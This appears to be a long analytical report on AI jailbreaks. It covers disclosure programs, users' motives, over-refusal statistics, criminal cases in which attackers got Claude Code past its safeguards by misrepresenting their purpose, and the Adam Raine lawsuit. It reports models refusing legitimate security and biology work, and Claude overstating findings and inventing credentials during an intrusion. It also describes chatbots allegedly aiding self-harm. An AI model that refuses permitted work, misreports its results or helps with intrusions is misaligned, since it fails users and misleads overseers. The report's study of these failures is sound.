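Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program, set up in 2026 after the trouble over Fable 5, by contrast lets anyone submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. The program pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks that target Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same open terms for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons. They suspect that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber program is the open one.

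Both writers have a stake. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. One such case doesn't show how a company treats reports in general. But the exclusions and confidentiality terms are in the companies' published rules, so the central criticism is hard to dismiss as a personal grievance.

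Poor staffing may explain some of the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to liability, because a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. If they are right, a company can reduce its legal risk by not acknowledging a report, even though acknowledging it would make users safer.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, tell all affected companies at once and let the researcher publish after a limited period. It would also publish how long companies take to fix the jailbreaks reported to them, which would fill a gap in the evidence.

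### Private reports and public posts

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has been a body of this kind for conventional software security since 1988, and it has already handled jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked with nearly the same wording on many companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The center notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025, and published on April 25, seven weeks later. X, whose Grok chatbot was also affected, was not notified until April 8.

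The CERT Coordination Center wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but of the seven vendors it lists, only DeepSeek has a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. The case shows that one report can reach a whole industry at once, which a confidential bounty can't do, but it provides much less evidence that the reports led to lasting repairs.

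Posting a jailbreak on social media skips the waiting period, so attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time. Attackers can use it immediately, while the developer still has to reproduce the attack, design a fix and check that the fix doesn't block too much. It is hard to see what could justify that head start when the method yields detailed help with weapons.

One advantage of public posting is that a company can't quietly ignore it. A private report to an unresponsive company leaves the weakness open, and other people may find it independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so a researcher who keeps quiet can't assume that nobody else knows. The usual compromise in software security is a deadline, after which the researcher may publish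 whether or not the company has acted. For jailbreaks, a researcher could then announce that the weakness exists, which models it affects and how long the company has known, while withholding the prompt and the dangerous answers.

Giving a developer time to fix a jailbreak before publishing it doesn't work well for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. A private warning could still influence what the developer releases next.

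## Why users jailbreak, and whether it yields novel outputs

Few of the people who jailbreak chatbots are testing them for a developer. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter (231) had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused to give. Weekly users made up 36% of the representative sample screened for the survey, so roughly one British adult in eleven had tried this. The definition is broad enough to include anyone who reworded an innocent question after a refusal, and nobody checked whether the attempts worked.

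Slightly more than half of the 231 people wanted entertainment, and similar numbers wanted to explore what the chatbot could do or to get specific information. Many gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book and couldn't get the chatbot to describe a gory scene. The questionnaire offered only those three reasons and a space for others, so it was unlikely to identify people who wanted help with a crime.

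### Play, research, protest and harm

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is the fullest account of jailbreaking as play. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for it in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, artists, employees of Microsoft and Google, and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Alex Albert, who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, told Fortune (2023) that a successful one felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

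Some of the 28 interviewees were professional testers or researchers, and others wanted a job in the field or attention online. Several worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One hoped to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. This is about the closest the interviews come to protest, the motive with the least evidence. A researcher named Burrell suggests in The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023) that jailbreaks give people a sense of control over new technology, but this is an observer's interpretation.

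Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, which partly reflects whom they interviewed. They looked for people who shared their methods openly, and someone planning a fraud has little reason to do that or to accept an interview. They also chose not to report percentages, so the study shows which motives exist but not how common each is.

Shared prompts provide a wider sample but less evidence of motive. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, and 28 kept developing them for more than 100 days. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the sharing is amateur work. Most of the jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for role-playing games. Under one popular type, ChatGPT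 declined to write some campaign emails because its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires", which strongly suggests that people wanted sexual content from that jailbreak.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 conversations that fans of Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female student, posted on a forum. Human annotators found no testing purpose in 300. They classed 109 as technical tests, 70 as attempts to draw Luda out on social issues, 59 as attempts to "tame" her or treat the chat as a dating game, and 51 as hate speech or harassment. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and the fans chose which conversations to post.

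Automatic counts from chat logs are even harder to interpret. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers 2.2 million conversations. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's text and the chatbot's as toxic. This rule would count an exchange of friendly swearing but miss a polite request for help with a poisoning.

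Some criminals pay for unrestricted chatbots. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription service that advertised to cybercriminals and resold jailbroken access to Grok. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another seller offers a service called Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Customers of such services don't have to jailbreak anything themselves, so a survey of jailbreakers would miss them.

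Nobody knows what share of jailbreakers intend harm. It is probably small, but could still amount to many people. If one in a thousand of the British adults who had tried jailbreaking meant harm, that would be about 5,000 people.

### What "novel" could mean

People who credit jailbreaks with novel outputs may mean variety, or how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request many times. They may also mean originality, or how far a good answer departs from what people have already written. Often the output is novel only because the model would normally refuse to produce it. For example, a chatbot might give a drug recipe that is new to the user but has been in chemistry books for decades. This kind of novelty proves little, since a jailbreak provides prohibited content by definition.

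There is good evidence that training after the initial stage makes models' outputs less varied. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that aligned models did worse on several tasks that reward unpredictability, including games like rock paper scissors, in which a predictable player loses. Aligned models also tended to write poems that were broadly enjoyable but perhaps less powerful.

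Whether a jailbreak could restore the variety depends on what removed it. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that many researchers blame safety training. It argues that safety calls for similar answers, while creative work benefits from different ones. If those researchers are right, bypassing the safeguards might help.

More recent experiments make that less likely. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers already become very similar after instruction tuning, the first stage of alignment, in which a model learns from example answers. Training a model just to answer in a set format was enough to bring out this similarity. Base models also converged on particular answers when prompted in certain ways. Much of the sameness therefore seems to come from the original training text, and a jailbreak doesn't change what a model learned from it. A jailbreak can get a model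 to write a story it would otherwise refuse to write, but the plot will probably still be one the model tends to produce.

Users can try to get more variety without a jailbreak by raising a setting called temperature. If a model gives each possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the probability of choosing that word is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Take two words whose scores differ by 3. At *T* = 1 the model prefers the higher-scoring word by about 20 to 1, and at *T* = 2 by only about 4.5 to 1. But the less likely word gains whether it is inspired or nonsensical. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a review, finds that higher temperature adds incoherence more than novelty, and that advanced prompting techniques don't make the output more creative either. Using a base model may work better for people who can get one, though base models are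 harder to direct. Researchers have also proposed training on more diverse data.

No published study appears to compare the creativity of jailbroken answers with that of ordinary ones. A fairly simple experiment could do so. Researchers could give one model the same permitted writing tasks with and without a jailbreak, then ask readers who don't know which answers are which to rate their creativity. Many jailbreaks assign the model a character, which alone could change the style, so researchers would also need answers written under an equally long role-playing prompt that doesn't try to bypass the safeguards.

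The indirect evidence is mixed. Experiments on the jailbreak tax found that jailbreaks often make models less accurate, but errors that would ruin a calculation don't necessarily ruin a story. Removing refusals from a model's weights can also affect unrelated behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports such side effects in a test of 21,600 stock-market decisions, which neither the original nor the altered models ever refused to make. These side effects don't necessarily make the altered models more creative writers.

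Many people who use chatbots for fiction may not want much novelty. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analyzed 573,453 English conversations with a free version of ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% involved fiction. A few heavy users account for most of that, and the share falls to 7.1% when each user counts once. The average user with at least two fiction conversations reused an earlier opening prompt, exactly or nearly, about 42% of the time. Among the ten heaviest users the figure was 85%, and one of them started almost the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times. Gupta and colleagues think many of these people enjoy seeing a familiar story turn out slightly differently.

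A refusal can occasionally lead to something more original than the user had planned. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. Unable to get it, the person asked for a scene of the two discussing their feelings, and found the result much more entertaining.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal gives users a stronger reason to jailbreak than the hope of novelty. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock on the grounds that doing so was illegal. But people also pick locks as a hobby, for a living, or because they have lost their keys.

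Current models still make this kind of mistake on some subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests about biological research. Three models refused more than half of the requests that the researchers had written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals were a poor guide to risk. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested agents on deciding whether to carry out an action. Models stopped in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, but went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped.

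These rates are compatible with those of the classifier that refused only 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, because both tests deliberately used cases that models were likely to get wrong. If one request in a thousand is about a sensitive area of biology and a safeguard refuses half of those, it refuses 0.05% of all requests.

Content filters can also disrupt fiction. In user tests for *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), OpenAI's filters interrupted fantasy combat because the descriptions were violent. Players became frustrated when they couldn't take actions the game's rules allowed.

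### Security work and political censorship

Security staff have one of the better reasons to want a way around a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often refused authorized defensive work because defending a network involves many of the same words as attacking it. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software. They refused more often when users explicitly said they had permission.

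That last result weakens the usual advice to explain the purpose of a request honestly. The models' caution is understandable, since an attacker can give the same explanation and a model can't check it. But the defender still needs an answer, perhaps during an attack. Campbell and colleagues are especially concerned about automated defensive agents, which can't reword a refused request or try again.

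A jailbreak might get the work done, but it isn't dependable enough for security staff who need help every day. It could introduce errors into a live system's defenses, and the developer could block the method or close the account when staff most need help.

Refusals that enforce political censorship often protect a government rather than anyone's safety. For instance, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A user who gets past this kind of block to learn some history harms nobody, which makes this one of the strongest moral cases for jailbreaking.

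The practical case is weaker. A jailbreak can only bring out what the model has learned, and if its developer removed or slanted the relevant texts before training, the answer may be wrong even though the model no longer refuses. People living under censorship have the most reason to ask but the fewest independent sources to check the answer against. They may also face punishment if the provider keeps a record of the conversation. Users elsewhere can ask another company's chatbot. There is little evidence on how often people jailbreak models for this purpose or how accurate the answers are.

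### Alternatives to a jailbreak

Verified access suits security staff best. The provider checks who a customer is, then relaxes certain safeguards for that account, so the model doesn't have to judge an unsupported claim of permission. But it can exclude students and volunteers who have no employer to vouch for them, and it is useless to someone who has to hide their identity from the provider or the state.

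An adjustable setting would often be enough for fiction. A novelist could allow gore without getting any help with real violence. But children want the same setting. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), young users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, asked for "an option to turn off the censorship thingys". One was a 13-year-old who liked role-playing with mafia bosses and wanted to punch them before a warning appeared. A provider that offers the setting only to adults has to check ages, which means everyone gives up some privacy.

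An open model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider, and nobody can suspend the user's account. That makes it the best of the three for avoiding censorship, if the model itself isn't censored. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI* also suggests a privately run model for games. But users need suitable hardware, and the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones. An altered model may also make up answers when it lacks the information, and it will help someone who wants to harass a neighbor.

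### Offensive, deceptive and sexual material

Much of the material that safeguards block is legal but breaks a social norm. Sexual content is the most common example. Gupta and colleagues classed about 10% of the conversations in their sample as sexually explicit, but didn't record how many involved a jailbreak. The sample may overstate demand, because the service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted prohibited content.

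Public forums give a different impression. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for people with AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Romance and companionship were each the main topic of about six times as many posts. However, some of the forums ban explicit posts, and a post mainly about companionship could mention sex without counting toward the 8%.

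Whether such material harms anyone depends largely on who sees it and whom it depicts. One person told Inie and colleagues that nobody should care if a private chatbot is rude to the only user who can see it. A user who deliberately provokes an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. This is a good argument for leaving adults' private fiction alone, but it doesn't cover users who come for help. When one interviewee tested a counseling chatbot by describing some fairly ordinary personal problems, it suggested suicide. It might have given the same answer to someone in real distress.

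The argument also fails once the material affects a real person. A user in Gupta and colleagues' sample asked for fake news articles about a well-known actor and about a McDonald's milkshake that caused mass food poisoning. These are harmless jokes if only the user reads them, but posted without a label they would deceive readers and could damage reputations. Similarly, a sexual story about an invented adult affects only its reader, but one about a colleague uses someone who never agreed to it and harms them if it circulates, even where the text is legal. Sexual images of real people can be illegal.

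AI systems can produce output that hurts people without being jailbroken. A fan-fiction writer was deeply upset to learn that a devoted reader had been entering each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one early. The requests bypassed no safeguard, and better refusals would not have prevented the writer's distress.

Users who want fewer limits also share services with people who want more. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that some Character.AI users look for openly romantic or sexual role-play. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, people recommended services with looser moderation, but many also reported unsolicited sexual advances from chatbots. Individual filter settings would serve both groups better than one filter for everybody.

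Users who provoke a chatbot in private for fun can affect other users when the results become public. The chatbot Luda became popular in South Korea in early 2021, and some users steered it into hate speech and other offensive answers. The controversy led the developer to shut down the service for a long time while fixing and rebranding it, so people who had only wanted to chat lost access too.

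## Reported cases of crime and personal harm

Only case reports can show that someone outside a laboratory used a jailbroken model to steal records or hurt a person, since experiments show only what such a model can do. A good report establishes that the event happened, who lost what, and whether the offender had to get past a safeguard. It can't show how often such cases occur, and it rarely shows whether the crime would have happened without the AI.

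### What developers' reports leave out

The companies whose models the criminals used reported many of the best-known cases. They hold the conversation records, so they can see things outsiders can't, but they also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had identified, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

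Case studies seldom include people who gave up after a refusal, because those people caused no damage. Case studies also miss people who succeeded without being detected. Published cases can therefore exaggerate how often misuse succeeds and understate how much of it there is. For a separate analysis of hacking, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught half of all such accounts, there were about 1,660, and if it caught one in twenty, there were more than 16,000. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer, and the company may not know either. Bans would also rise if detection improved while misuse stayed the same.

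All the hacking cases below involve Claude, partly because Anthropic publishes so much about misuse of its own models. This is poor evidence that criminals prefer Claude, since misuse of open models on private computers leaves no records for the developer to publish.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these reports, because it both warns about attacks on networks and promotes Claude for defending them. But in each report it admits that its safeguards failed for a time, which makes the basic facts more believable. Its interpretations need more caution, especially its estimates of how much the AI contributed.

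### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the group, it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified organizations.

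The operators misrepresented their purpose to get Claude to take part. This was a jailbreak under NIST's definition because they intended to get around the model's restrictions. Safeguards eventually detected the sustained activity, and the operators lost their accounts. By then they had taken user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data from some of the victims. Anthropic names no victims and gives no estimate of the cost, so the size of the damage is unknown.

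The most quoted figure is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing stolen credentials and sorting data. People picked the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. If two minutes of review went with one hour of work, and ten minutes with four hours, the person accounted for about 3% or 4% of the total time. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10% to 20%, so it evidently wasn't just counting hours, but it doesn't explain how it measured effort.

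Counting commands gives a routine scan the same weight as the decision to attack a particular ministry. Anthropic also treats the speed of the operation, several requests per second at its peak, as proof that the model was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing every request. But an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so speed is weak evidence of how many decisions the model was making. The evidence for heavy automation is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

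Claude also frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. Some of the credentials it reported didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors look like the jailbreak tax, but AI agents also invent results during permitted work, and nobody ran the same operation as an authorized test to see how many mistakes Claude would have made anyway.

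Some security researchers doubted the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more from these models than everyone else. The false results and the small number of confirmed intrusions suggest that the attackers had many of the same frustrations as other users, which partly answers his objection.

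More seriously, Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations look for the same intruder on their own networks. Without them, outsiders had little way to confirm the campaign. Anthropic did include such indicators for several of the cases in its September 2026 report.

Even if every detail is right, the jailbreak may not have given the group a new kind of attack. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already used, and a well-funded state group could presumably have hired people to run those tools. The jailbreak probably let the group attack more targets at once with fewer staff.

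### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort money from several international targets. According to The Japan Times (2025), the operation affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The hacker obtained health records and financial information and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

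If 17 victims had each paid the highest demand, the hacker would have collected $8.5 million, but these figures don't show what anyone paid. Patients whose medical records the hacker obtained lost privacy even if no one paid.

The evidence that Claude took part is fairly good, because Anthropic had records of its use. It is less clear how much the crime depended on a jailbreak. The safeguards failed to stop the operation, but a coding agent may carry out an intruder's commands without detecting an intrusion, so the intruder would have no refusal to overcome. Anthropic later noted that the intruder started with compromised virtual private networks that gave access to the victims' internal systems, and that people directed this operation much more closely than the espionage campaign. Claude probably made the thefts faster, but nobody has estimated by how much.

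### The breach of Mexican government systems

A case from early 2026 is better evidence of a jailbreak because an outside company found it and the developer confirmed it. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was looking for signs of recent attacks when it found publicly accessible records that included long conversations between a hacker and Claude. In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an Anthropic representative says the hacker kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked. Claude at first warned about malicious intent, and it still refused some requests after the attacks began.

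Gambit reported that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen from the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state and local bodies. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code. Gambit initially said the campaign lasted about a month. By its April technical report, it had extended this to two and a half months, according to Live Science.

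The damage is less certain than the jailbreak. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Several of the other bodies didn't immediately comment. The headline figure of 195 million taxpayer records shouldn't be read as 195 million living victims, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. The total could include companies, people who have died or duplicate entries. Gambit didn't know what the hacker had done with the data, if anything.

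Gambit and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of the other chatbot, ChatGPT. Gambit said that ChatGPT advised the hacker on how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. OpenAI said that its tools refused the attempts that broke its policies. Both accounts could be true if the hacker also asked questions that looked harmless, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether they are.

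Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had something to gain from a dramatic story. But Anthropic confirmed the most important point, that the hacker got past Claude's safeguards, even though doing so did not help its own reputation.

There is also stronger evidence that the jailbreak made a difference here than in the espionage campaign. The hacker asked Claude where else to find government identities and which systems to look in next, and Claude produced thousands of reports with ready-to-use plans. Someone with a finished plan and a trained team would have had less need to ask. But the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, which would have exposed the agencies to other hackers too. The conversations can't show how far this hacker would have got without Claude.

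### Larger operations in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its hacking cases involved substantial thefts of data.

| Attackers | Reported damage | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency; email from at least eight organizations | How many of the more than 20 organizations targeted lost data |
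| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data belonging to about 200 customers of another company | Whether they could control customers' home car chargers, as they claimed |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Students' personal data from an education company; names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian agency | How many of the dozen or more "possible" new software flaws found in one month were real |
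| A French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions; unauthorized administrator accounts on at least four websites | Whether anyone used the records against the people in them |

In one of the ShinyHunters thefts, the attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Microsoft partly corroborated the account of the Russian operation in July, when it published its own description of the method the spies used against hotel guests. Anthropic linked the spies to a known Russian group, which is also consistent with earlier public reporting.

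News coverage can make the other cases look better supported than they are. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the main operations clearly and attributes the findings to Anthropic, but it summarizes the company's report rather than investigating the cases independently.

These cases are strong evidence that criminals and spies misuse Claude, but much weaker evidence that they jailbreak it. Anthropic describes the operations in far more detail than any refusals the attackers had to overcome. It says that persistent attackers try to get around its safeguards, but this doesn't establish that they did so in each case. Much of a hacker's work, such as writing a script to export a database, is identical to ordinary programming, so a model may help with it without being jailbroken. In February 2026, Amazon researchers reported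 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices, but that alone doesn't show that the group jailbroke a model.

Stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, make account enforcement harder because the activity appears under an innocent customer's name. If the developer suspends that account, the customer loses service and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys, and Microsoft has sued over a scheme that involved similar stolen access. Using a stolen key isn't a jailbreak, because it doesn't make the model more willing to answer.

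Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. This may be because of their safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. There was at least some demand for stronger models, since one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

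The company argues that several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. This claim is an investigator's judgment and, unlike the controlled trials of uplift, has no comparison group working without AI. It is more plausible for the lone activist than for Russian intelligence, which has other ways to find skilled people.

### The death of Adam Raine

The best-known dispute about jailbreaking and personal harm concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

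According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to regard it as his closest confidant. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

The family also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before the launch of the GPT-4o model, it replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to leave the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content but told the model to take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in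 TIME that the amended complaint changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase any damages.

According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The increase followed the February change, but that doesn't prove the change caused it. A teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often under the old rules too.

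OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its filing, described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company cites his statements that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used the chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. He also told ChatGPT that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

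OpenAI also argued that Adam repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety mechanisms, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), and that he broke the company's terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The Decoder notes that an OpenAI developer had described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned" in its interactions with users. This criticism is about the model in general and doesn't show what happened in Adam's conversations.

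Unusually, a detailed record of the conversations survives, but each side has quoted the parts that help it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint used selected passages that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. A December update said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public. Even a complete transcript couldn't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

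The case is now grouped with several other suits against OpenAI, which are listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) on a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Courts usually do this well before a trial, and the approval is not a ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible or whether Adam circumvented its safeguards.

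### Whether a distressed user's wording is a jailbreak

The two sides partly disagree about what the safeguards were. If OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide, a user did not bypass a safeguard simply by continuing the conversation. OpenAI's defense could still hold, because the complaint itself says that the model was also instructed not to encourage or enable self-harm. Giving practical help could have broken those instructions even if continuing the conversation did not. The court would need to look at particular answers and the rules in force when ChatGPT gave them.

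Intent, which NIST's definition requires, is also hard to establish. A person in crisis may reword a question because they are ashamed, afraid that someone will intervene, or unsure what they want, rather than to get around a restriction. A user who knowingly gives a false reason to get a prohibited answer comes closer to the ordinary meaning of a jailbreak. This still differs from the Mexican case, in which the hacker wanted to harm other people. Safeguards against self-harm exist to protect the user, including from requests the user makes deliberately.

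The 100 or more referrals to help could support either side. They show that ChatGPT often responded as a safety measure should, but they also suggest that it received repeated signs that Adam was in danger, which makes it harder to argue that his wording hid his condition. Their timing matters because a referral made after a harmful answer would do little to defend that answer, and a long series of earlier warnings would raise the question of why ChatGPT later gave any practical help.

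Calling Adam's messages a jailbreak also shifts attention from the product to the user. That may be fair when a professional spends hours looking for a weakness, but it is less fair when a developer can expect the behavior. Many people with suicidal thoughts conceal them, including from doctors and relatives, so a safeguard for this group has to work even when they are evasive.

A system that judges each message separately will have trouble with evasive wording, but a pattern across weeks of conversations is harder to disguise. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system determines that a teenager may be in distress. A timely alert could still help even if the teenager then gets past a refusal.

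## The Fable 5 suspension and the scoring of jailbreak severity

The US government's response to a jailbreak in June 2026 left customers without Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks. Nobody has reported an attack that used the jailbreak, so the response did more visible harm than the jailbreak did. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common standard for judging severity.

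### From release to suspension and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in its Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), warned that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

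Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

After the US government learned of the report, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were abroad or in the United States. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

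The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users. An American company with one foreign programmer could also have had to separate its users by nationality.

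On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for access at that point.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the ban, describes a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The account Anthropic published on June 30 adds the exploit. The two accounts can be reconciled, since the company wrote the first within hours of receiving the directive. The addition matters because Anthropic's later list of what Fable's safeguards should block classes exploit development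 as "high-risk dual use", meaning legitimate security work that could also do great harm. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk.

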